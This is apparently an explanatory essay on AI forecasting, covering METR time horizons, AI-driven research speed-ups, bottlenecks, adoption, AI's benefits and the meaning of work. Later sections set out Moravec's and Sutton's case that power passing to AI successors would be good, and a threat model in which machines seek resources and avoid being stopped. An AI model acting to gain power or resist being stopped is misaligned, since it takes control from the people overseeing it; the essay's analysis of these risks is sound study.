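The forecaster's choice of target is much less certain than the trend. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a software team. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon would be enough. If the target were a 40-year career, or 80,000 hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon would need 12.3 doublings to reach it, which would take about four years at the faster pace. Kokotajlo cut his target from a three-year horizon to a one-year horizon, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

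Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will take the same time. Someone who can manage a five-year project can usually manage a ten-year one, so later doublings may be easier. If the next doubling takes 4 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and infinitely many take 40 months.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Yet models have progressed faster on the harder stretch. By Lee's figures, they went from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, doubling about every six months, and then from 40 minutes to 12 hours in fourteen months,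 doubling about every three and a half months. The recent pace therefore cannot be put down to easy tasks, which would have been a reason to expect a slowdown.

### Extending the speed-up of AI research

AI now helps to build its successors, so a forecaster can estimate how much AI speeds up research and extrapolate that figure instead. Lifland and colleagues did this for programming in August 2026. They call the speed-up "uplift" and extrapolate the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. They use this to forecast the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

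Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Since (20 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 19, the uplift minus 1 has to double 4.2 times, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. The target is easier to defend than a time horizon, but the starting value is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic, surveyed in April, put it at about 4. Starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

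On 5 November METR published a broader estimate, of how fast Anthropic improves its models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

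Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, close to 2^0.8, or 1.74. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then estimated when a company would have a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning that it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. One method extends recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, without further acceleration, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the productivity gains that staff report and gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate.

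These methods agree partly because they share evidence. Several rely on data from one company and extend about a year of acceleration. If that acceleration was a single jump, there is no trend to extend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only from the unreleased models.

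Outsiders cannot check those, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR concedes that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible in a company that says progress may soon be twice as fast.

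METR takes no payment from the companies, although they let it use their models for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence. They warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster than it was.

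### A year of revisions at the AI Futures Project

The project's forecasts show how much these choices matter. Its 2025 scenario had companies automating coding early in 2027. By December 2025, when the group published a full forecasting model, its two lead forecasters had moved their dates much later. They have been moving them earlier ever since.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
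|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder target | 2027 | 2027 |

In spring the AI Futures Project said it had changed its forecast because METR had improved its set of tasks, new models had kept up with the fast trend, and the forecasters had shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. In August they added uplift and company revenue as alternatives to time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. METR's report on Anthropic was the largest reason for the November change. The forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

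The range around the medians is wide. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. All these dates assume no deliberate slowdown, although the same forecasters call for one.

### Whether present methods lack something

Different inputs and definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The RAND researchers observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. One source of disagreement is whether today's methods can reach the target without a new idea.

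LeCun thinks they cannot, because language models lack a good world model, an internal model of how things behave that an agent can use to predict the results of its actions and so choose between them. He considers text a poor source for one, since people never write down much of what they know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train the largest language models.

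LeCun argues that training a network to predict video in full detail works badly because nobody can predict where every shard of a dropped glass will land. He wants networks that make more abstract predictions, such as that the glass will break, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds them. He made his remark about the 17-year-old learner driver after the Riemann proof, which shows that the proof has not changed his mind.

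The proof counts against the broader claim that language models cannot plan, since nobody finds a long proof without planning, but it is weak evidence about glasses and cars. Someone persuaded by LeCun therefore has a good reason to expect HLMI late, because HLMI includes physical work. They have a weaker reason to doubt that LEAP's AGI could come soon.

Other sceptics point to models' lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Engineers normally stop adjusting a model's internal numbers before releasing it, so it does not improve with practice as an employee does. It can read notes from earlier sessions, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that notes are a poor substitute. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Retraining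 a model after each day's work would not easily solve this, because networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones.

METR's measurements mostly don't test this problem, because they compare a model with a person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the project is often much faster, by up to ten times on the estimate Naam cites. If a model had to match that employee, the target would rise by up to 3.3 doublings, adding up to about 13 months at the faster pace. That delay is substantial but limited, unless some jobs depend on learning that notes cannot replace.

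METR's researchers saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and were not confident. Marcus, a sceptic, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent gain comes from conventional software attached to the models, such as programs that run and check their code. He takes this as support for his view that scaling up networks is not enough. He may be right about the cause, but if engineers can add what is missing piece by piece, the need for more than scaling is a weaker reason to expect a long wait.

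### Whether test scores carry over to real work

METR's tasks, like most of the tests in the indices that forecasters extend, are self-contained and have answers that a computer can mark. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such contrived tasks, timed on a small and biased sample of people, show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its researchers found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

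Companies have begun to publish internal data on AI's performance. Naam recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI published how often AI succeeded at its researchers' tasks, by task length, for each month from January to July. Google DeepMind then published a similar chart for a single period, and in November OpenAI released an update with a revised method and a longer series.

By Naam's adjusted calculation, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine. He finds that benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

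A 33-fold gap amounts to only five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. Whether the gap is growing matters much more. Naam says it is, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Part of the shortfall may come from tasks that fail for reasons a better model cannot fix. If one request in ten is impossible as stated, 80% success overall requires 89% on the others. Naam adjusts for vague requests and faulty tools and finds that this makes little difference to the conclusions, but the size of the adjustment is a guess.

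Lee gives reasons to expect such a gap. Tasks at work are often connected to other tasks, and many require dealing with other people. Sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing, and the goals may change partway through a project. Even when the work is finished, people may disagree about whether it was done well.

METR has begun to test work that is harder to mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that progress is getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

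Engineers have more trouble training models for work that a computer cannot check, where success is vague or takes years to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. Forecasters who predict early dates think that skill on checkable work will largely carry over to this work, or that models will help solve the training problem. Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

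### Whether research speed-ups compound

If AI makes AI research faster, better AI should make it faster still, and this feedback is the core of the argument for an intelligence explosion. But researchers also need computers for their experiments, and AI does not make those appear. A standard formula from economics shows how much this matters. Let L be the amount of useful research labour, human and artificial, let C be the compute available for experiments, and let

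pace = L^a × C^(1−a),

where a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour. If a is 0.5 and compute stays fixed, labour has to become 2.9 times as productive to speed up progress by 1.7. This is why Lifland and colleagues insist that a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress as a whole is much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

The same formula can support the sceptics. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, but if they were right, and a 12-fold gain in labour raised the pace only 1.7-fold, *a* would be about 0.21. Doubling the pace again without more compute would then take a further 26-fold gain in labour. If labour and compute could not substitute for each other at all, extra labour would soon stop raising the pace.

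Programmers' behaviour when code becomes easy to produce partly shows how far coding can substitute for other work. By Thorstad's reasoning about bottlenecks, if coding is half the work of a project and the rest cannot speed up, instant coding can at most double the output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses this kind of reasoning to infer how much research speeds up when programmers produce more code. If they produce far more than twice as much, they must be using some of it in place of other work, for instance by testing many ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. This helps, but it does not mean that they find good ideas as fast as they write code. Kwa presents the modelling as a personal opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

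A more direct test, by METR, found that AI helped only a little. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR roughly estimates that each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. METR estimates that even the best model is cheaper than human work only up to a budget of $3,300. The models tested are already out of date, and contestants had already improved this program unusually thoroughly, so the poor returns may not be typical.

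Spending also complicates the evidence from Anthropic. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the company's acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also spend on experiments and staff, so the two findings may be compatible. To the extent that spending caused the acceleration, Anthropic's own AI contributed less to it, and progress will slow when spending does.

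Those who expect speed-ups to compound can point to progress since August, which has been faster than their own model predicted. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if improvements in software alone can sustain the feedback. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but says it is hard to know exactly by how much. According to his summary, METR concludes that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models, but thinks the pace could by default increase further.

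### Whether adoption lags behind ability

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its abilities improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. In 1900, nearly two decades after Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they had redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

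Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital needs to know how often a system fails and who is responsible when it does, and it can't learn either from a high average score.

AI adoption has been much faster in programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. But programmers already work on computers, can test the code AI writes, and can undo most mistakes. Revenue from coding tools is therefore a poor guide to how soon a hospital will let AI run a ward.

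Slow adoption has no effect on the date of HLMI, which depends only on what is feasible. It does affect when people lose jobs or see the benefits, which may be what many people asking about dates want to know. But it does little to slow AI research, because AI companies use their own tools within days of building them. Narayanan and Kapoor differ most on this point from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect the decisive changes to happen inside those companies first.

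Narayanan and Kapoor reply that some abilities cannot develop inside a company. An AI has to learn them in the world, where mistakes hurt people, so developers have to proceed gradually. Their main example is driverless cars. Companies had to expand from one set of streets to the next and show that the cars were safe before authorities let them go further, however good the software looked in simulation.

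## Reasons for hope

Slow adoption would delay the benefits of abler machines as well as the harms, and some of the people building those machines expect the benefits to be enormous. Their case for welcoming machines that surpass us has five premises:

1. Many human problems persist because of a shortage of intelligence.
2. Abler machines would relieve that shortage.
3. The gains would reach most people.
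4. The machines would do what people intend.
5. A good human life does not require being the best at anything.

If intelligence matters less than this, or the gains reach few people, the benefits will be smaller. If the machines do not do what people intend, the harm could outweigh all the benefits.

The most detailed hopeful case is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone on tasks that take weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman calls intelligence and energy the fundamental limits on human progress and expects both to become abundant in the 2030s. Kurzweil had similar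 hopes in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where, according to Fortune (2026), he predicted something close to a merger of people and computers by about 2045.

Amodei and Altman run companies that sell AI, so there is reason for caution about their optimism. Amodei writes that he usually says little about AI's benefits, partly because AI companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists.

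### Whether intelligence is the scarce ingredient

Amodei asks how much being cleverer would help with each kind of problem. He illustrates this idea, which economists call marginal returns, with an air force that has run out of planes, where more pilots would not help. He thinks being cleverer would help a great deal in biology. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they come from skill rather than luck. Biologists also knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.

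This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Scientists who make one famous discovery get more funding and better students, so they would make more discoveries even if the first was luck. Some of the 25 years were also spent on experiments that showed how the bacterial system works, and a cleverer biologist would have needed those too.

Other problems persist although people have known the solution for decades. Doctors have had a polio vaccine since 1955, but the wild virus survives in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where war and distrust keep vaccinators away from children. Amodei accepts that things other than intelligence can limit progress, including how fast cells grow, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, physical laws, and people's laws and habits. He thinks intelligence will make it possible to get around many of these limits in time. He is much less hopeful about peace and democracy,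 because both sides of a conflict can use AI, and it seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance.

### Results in breast screening and hurricane forecasting

Breast screening is a good test because people skilled at reading mammograms are scarce. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two screening methods. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

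According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or before the next round, compared with 73.8% without AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, with or without AI. Radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do.

The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers that doctors found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. ecancer reports this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a modest increase. The researchers set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can safely save scarce labour and find more cancers at screening, but it does not show that fewer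 women will die.

Three-day forecasts of a cyclone's path, strength and size from Google DeepMind's weather model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to *WeatherNext* (2026). That gain of roughly a day is about a decade of progress at the usual rate. Older models solve the equations of physics, whereas this one learned from nearly 5,000 past storms and about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible versions of each storm.

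The results have been useful in practice. About three days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in 2025, the model gave American forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly (Freedman, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, 2025). In October 2026 conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (KJZZ, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

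Missing data still limits such models. Instruments are sparse over the open ocean, where storms grow, and satellites see only part of each storm, as Kieu (2026) explains in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*. In September 2026 Hurricane Polo went from a tropical storm to Category 5 in 24 hours. But DeepMind's model predicts intensity well from data 100 times coarser than traditional models need, so the shortage of data mattered less than experts had thought. Nobody fully understands how the model does this. Forecasters still have to choose between models, because a single model can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, according to a National Hurricane Center official in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

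One system only reads mammograms and the other only forecasts weather, so neither is close to surpassing people in general. Someone who dreads superintelligence can welcome both. The case for hope therefore also depends on general machines bringing benefits that narrow tools cannot. Amodei answers that he has in mind a virtual biologist that would choose experiments, direct the people or robots that run them, and invent new methods. AI has already done something like this in mathematics, where research doesn't depend on slow laboratory experiments.

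### Trials, buildings and permission

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a good example of the wait for clinical trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's target and design the molecule, but even a more intelligent AI could not shorten the treatment period in a trial. The drug's Phase 3 trial, the last and largest stage of testing, began in September 2026. It will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks and should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The trial's leader, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well.

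AI has not yet made drugs more likely to work, either. A 2024 analysis reported by City News Service found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry average. In Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, 40% passed, about the same share as for other drugs. Both samples were small. As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

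According to the tracker, about 70% of drugs in general pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass Phase 3, so about 6% pass all three. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 85% without changing the others would raise the total only to about 8%.

Amodei replies that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect the effect. Regulators approved the Covid vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. That is a fair point, though governments also paid for factories before the results were in, which took political will. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) puts the usual time from drug candidate to approval at seven to eight years. It calls for reforms because AI would otherwise overload the approval system. If machines designed a hundred excellent drugs in 2027 and nothing else changed, patients would get them in about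 2034. All hundred could arrive together, so the wait would delay the benefit but not reduce it, except for the people who died in the meantime.

His forecast for cancer looks too optimistic even without this delay. He thinks deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more, and cites the fact that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century (1 − 0.98^100) and take 148 years to fall by 95%, so compressing a century of progress into a decade would not be quite enough.

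Construction is another bottleneck. Hospitals and power lines need workers, materials and permission, and neighbours can hold up a project for years. Altman suggests that if people had to make the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots could then mine, drive trucks and run factories to make more. This would help with labour, but today's robots are far from able to do it, and robots would not change planning rules.

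### Who would get the gains

Mobile phones spread quickly across sub-Saharan Africa without charity, and Amodei expects some AI-driven technology to spread the same way. He hopes about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year. At that rate, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years, roughly China's level today. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the late twentieth century grew by about 10% a year.

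Amodei has since put much more emphasis on what could go wrong. His January 2026 essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In 2024 he expected people to stay useful for some time, because they would do whatever part of each job AI could not. By 2026 he would "bet pretty strongly" against the job market adjusting as it did after earlier inventions, because AI is improving faster than people can retrain and will probably also be good at whatever new jobs appear. In May, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was changing this narrative, but in June Amodei still saw a "decent possibility" of large and lasting job losses.

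Economists often reply with the law of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because it frees time for operating. Similarly, people could have something to sell to machines that are better at everything. But the law does not guarantee that they would earn much. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for 10 pence, no employer who cares only about the result will pay that person more than 10 pence for it.

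Altman hopes that people will keep paying for human work, because we are "hard-wired" to care about one another and don't care much about machines. This is plausible for musicians and nurses. Amodei doubts that this preference would provide work for nearly everyone, and says that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than her care providers'.

Altman also cites the Industrial Revolution as an example of successful adjustment, which it eventually was. But the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, so a generation of workers saw little of the gain.

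Governments could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income, as Amodei proposes if job losses prove permanent, but they might not. He argues that democracy depends partly on the economy needing most people, and that people it no longer needs may lose their influence. So the hope that gains will reach most people is strongest for cheap things such as vaccines, which are worth distributing anyway, and weakest for income and power.

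Both men make their hopes conditional on machines doing what people intend. Altman puts solving the alignment problem first, before wide access. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi complains that Altman still writes as though things will be fine, when by default they will not be. The attack on Hugging Face shows that the problem remains unsolved. Even perfectly obedient machines would be good for people only if the people giving the orders meant well.

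### Chess and Go after the machines won

Even if machines are safe and everyone has enough to live on, people might still lose something if machines did everything better. Board games are the best place to look for that loss, because machines already play them better than people do.

Chess is more popular than it was when Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 200 million registered accounts in 2025. Spectators follow human champions, and hardly anyone but specialists watches engines play each other, although the engines play far better. Children in places without strong teachers can train with an engine on a phone. But engines have also made cheating easy, and it is hard to prove. Top players now spend much of their time memorising openings that engines have checked.

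The effect on Go was harsher at first. Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo, saying that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He later said that losing to AI had felt like his world collapsing. He had learned Go as an art in which two people create something together, and felt that it no longer was one. But Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo a few months before Lee, went on to work with DeepMind and said that playing the program had improved his game.

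Other professionals also improved. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They measured the quality of each move by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move the program rated best. Quality had been roughly flat for decades and rose after AlphaGo. Players also made more new moves, and these were better than earlier novelties. A separate study by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that younger players gained more and that the gains came mostly early in the game, where players can memorise the program's moves. So some of the improvement probably comes from copying, though the new moves suggest that not all of it does.

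These examples support the claim that people can enjoy an activity, and get better at it, with no hope of being the best. Amodei argues that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't much mind. He enjoys swimming and video games without caring that others do them better. But Lee's case shows that being surpassed can be a real loss for the few people who are the best, and for anyone who thought their work added something new.

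Games are weak evidence about jobs, however. Chess tournaments exclude machines because the point is to see which person wins, but a patient wants a correct diagnosis and has no reason to exclude a machine. Chess also undermines the hope that people will stay in charge as partners. In 1998 Kasparov organised a match in which each player used a computer, and for some years a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. Engines then became so strong that the human partner added almost nothing. Kurzweil's idea that people will merge with machines faces the same problem. If the machines keep improving, either the brain soon contributes very little, or people change so much that it is unclear whether they have kept up or been replaced.

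### Work and meaning

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times higher and people would work about fifteen hours a week. Their lasting problem would be how to use their freedom, a prospect he dreaded. Income per person in Britain is now roughly five times what it was in 1930, but full-time employees still work more than 35 hours a week. People wanted more things, and many wanted to have more than their neighbours.

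Altman takes comfort from this. He says that a farmer of a thousand years ago would think many of us have "fake jobs", and he hopes that future jobs will look even more fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them. But all those new jobs appeared because employers still needed people, so Keynes's prediction has never had a proper test.

Unemployment gives some idea of what life without work can be like. When the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the sociologist Marie Jahoda and colleagues found that people with unlimited time did less than before and borrowed about half as many library books. They were also poor and ashamed, which a society made rich by AI might avoid. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko and colleagues reported that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although their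 days and incomes hardly changed. Since pensioners are not expected to work, this suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet an expectation, and expectations can change. Amodei similarly argues that society must break the link between producing economic value and self-worth.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which machines can do everything better than people, including much of what people do in their free time. People would not need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to choose their own furniture if a machine knew their taste better than they did. Even parents might wonder whether a machine would bring up their children better.

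Bostrom thinks much would remain, including pleasure, beauty and activities that are worth doing for themselves. People could also give themselves goals that require their own effort, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Some purposes come from other people, and if a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, no machine can do that for you. The purpose a doctor has, of preventing suffering that would otherwise happen, would become scarce. Bostrom accepts this as a real loss, though he thinks other gains could more than make up for it.

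The philosopher Bernard Suits had reached a similar conclusion in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" and argued that people in a utopia would do nothing else. He also worried that some of them would find life pointless unless they could believe their work was necessary. Games would not console people who feel this way. But although the need for cancer treatment is a good reason to provide it, it would be strange to want cancer to continue so that oncologists have something important to do.

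### Worth that does not depend on ability

Several traditions hold that people matter for reasons unrelated to their abilities. Jews and Christians believe that God made human beings in his image. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, concludes from this that a person's worth does not depend on skills, cognitive achievements or success. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning God, since it says that people are born equal in dignity, before they have achieved anything.

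A newborn baby can do less than a dog, and a person with severe dementia may never reason again, yet almost everyone thinks both have full human worth. If worth depended on ability, neither would have it in full. Humanists who base dignity on reason, as Immanuel Kant did, must explain why the baby has dignity, and they may have to accept that a reasoning machine has it too.

A sceptic can ask why belonging to one species should matter so much. Religious believers have an answer that others don't accept, and others can say only that we have special relationships to one another, as families do. But we can be hopeful without settling this question, as long as people don't lose their worth when machines outdo them. We have never based the worth of babies on ability, so we have no reason to start basing our own on it.

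This argument is about what people deserve, and they may not get it. When many countries extended the vote, their armies and factories needed ordinary people, and that need gave people bargaining power as well as dignity. Machines could take away that bargaining power without affecting people's dignity.

### Machines as heirs

Some people would welcome machine successors even if they replaced us. Moravec called intelligent robots our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. He expected them to outcompete us, and later wrote that we should give them every advantage and retire once we could no longer contribute. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has an argument for why this will happen, which he set out in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

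1. Nobody speaks for all of humanity or can impose one view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.
5. So power will pass to AI systems, or to people whom AI has enhanced.

Intelligence has given people power over other species, but the cleverest people rarely run countries, so the claim that more intelligent machines would gain power is less certain than it sounds. Even if the argument works, it shows only that machines will succeed us. Sutton separately claims that this would be good. He thinks we can choose to see the machines as our offspring, take pride in them, and regard their arrival as a great stage in the history of the universe. On this view, it matters that intelligence and creativity continue, whoever has them.

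One reply is that the machines might experience nothing. Bostrom has compared such a future to a Disneyland with no children, full of marvels that nobody enjoys. A second reply holds even if the machines are conscious and happy. Eight billion people are alive now, most want to go on living and to see their children do so, and someone else's better life does not compensate a person for losing their own. Comparing the machines to our children is also misleading, because children don't usually take their parents' homes and food, and parents die whether or not they have children.

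In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that if artificial beings would have better lives than ours, we should arrange for them to replace us. Nobody would have to die early if people simply had no more children. But living people also care about what happens after them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that everyone will die thirty days after our own natural death. He thinks most of us would lose interest in much of what we do, such as looking for cures or writing books, so we have a stake in people we will never meet. Moravec could answer that machine heirs might finish our projects. That might be enough for a scientist who only wants to know the answer, but not for someone who wants grandchildren.

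Nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they want machines to succeed them, and Moravec and Sutton have no authority to consent for them. Even the gentler version of this succession works only if the machines let people live out their lives in peace, so those who would welcome it depend on alignment as much as Altman and Amodei do.

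## Reasons for alarm

People who fear machines abler than themselves need not suppose that the machines will hate anyone. Their usual argument has five premises:

1. Greater ability brings greater power over what happens.
2. A machine can combine high ability with almost any goal.
3. Most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and to avoid being stopped.
4. Engineers cannot yet reliably give machines the goals they intend.
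5. Competition will lead people to put such machines in positions of power anyway.

If all five are true, people will probably lose control of their future to machines with goals that nobody chose. Humanity could then go extinct or survive under conditions the machines set.

### From Turing to Yudkowsky and Soares

In his 1951 BBC talk, Turing said that even if people could keep machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a more precise reason for worry in *Science* in 1960. A fast machine may finish acting before anyone notices a mistake, he wrote, so its makers had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program had learned to beat him, replied that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out what its programmer's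 instructions imply. Both could be right, since a program can follow its instructions exactly and still do something its author does not want.

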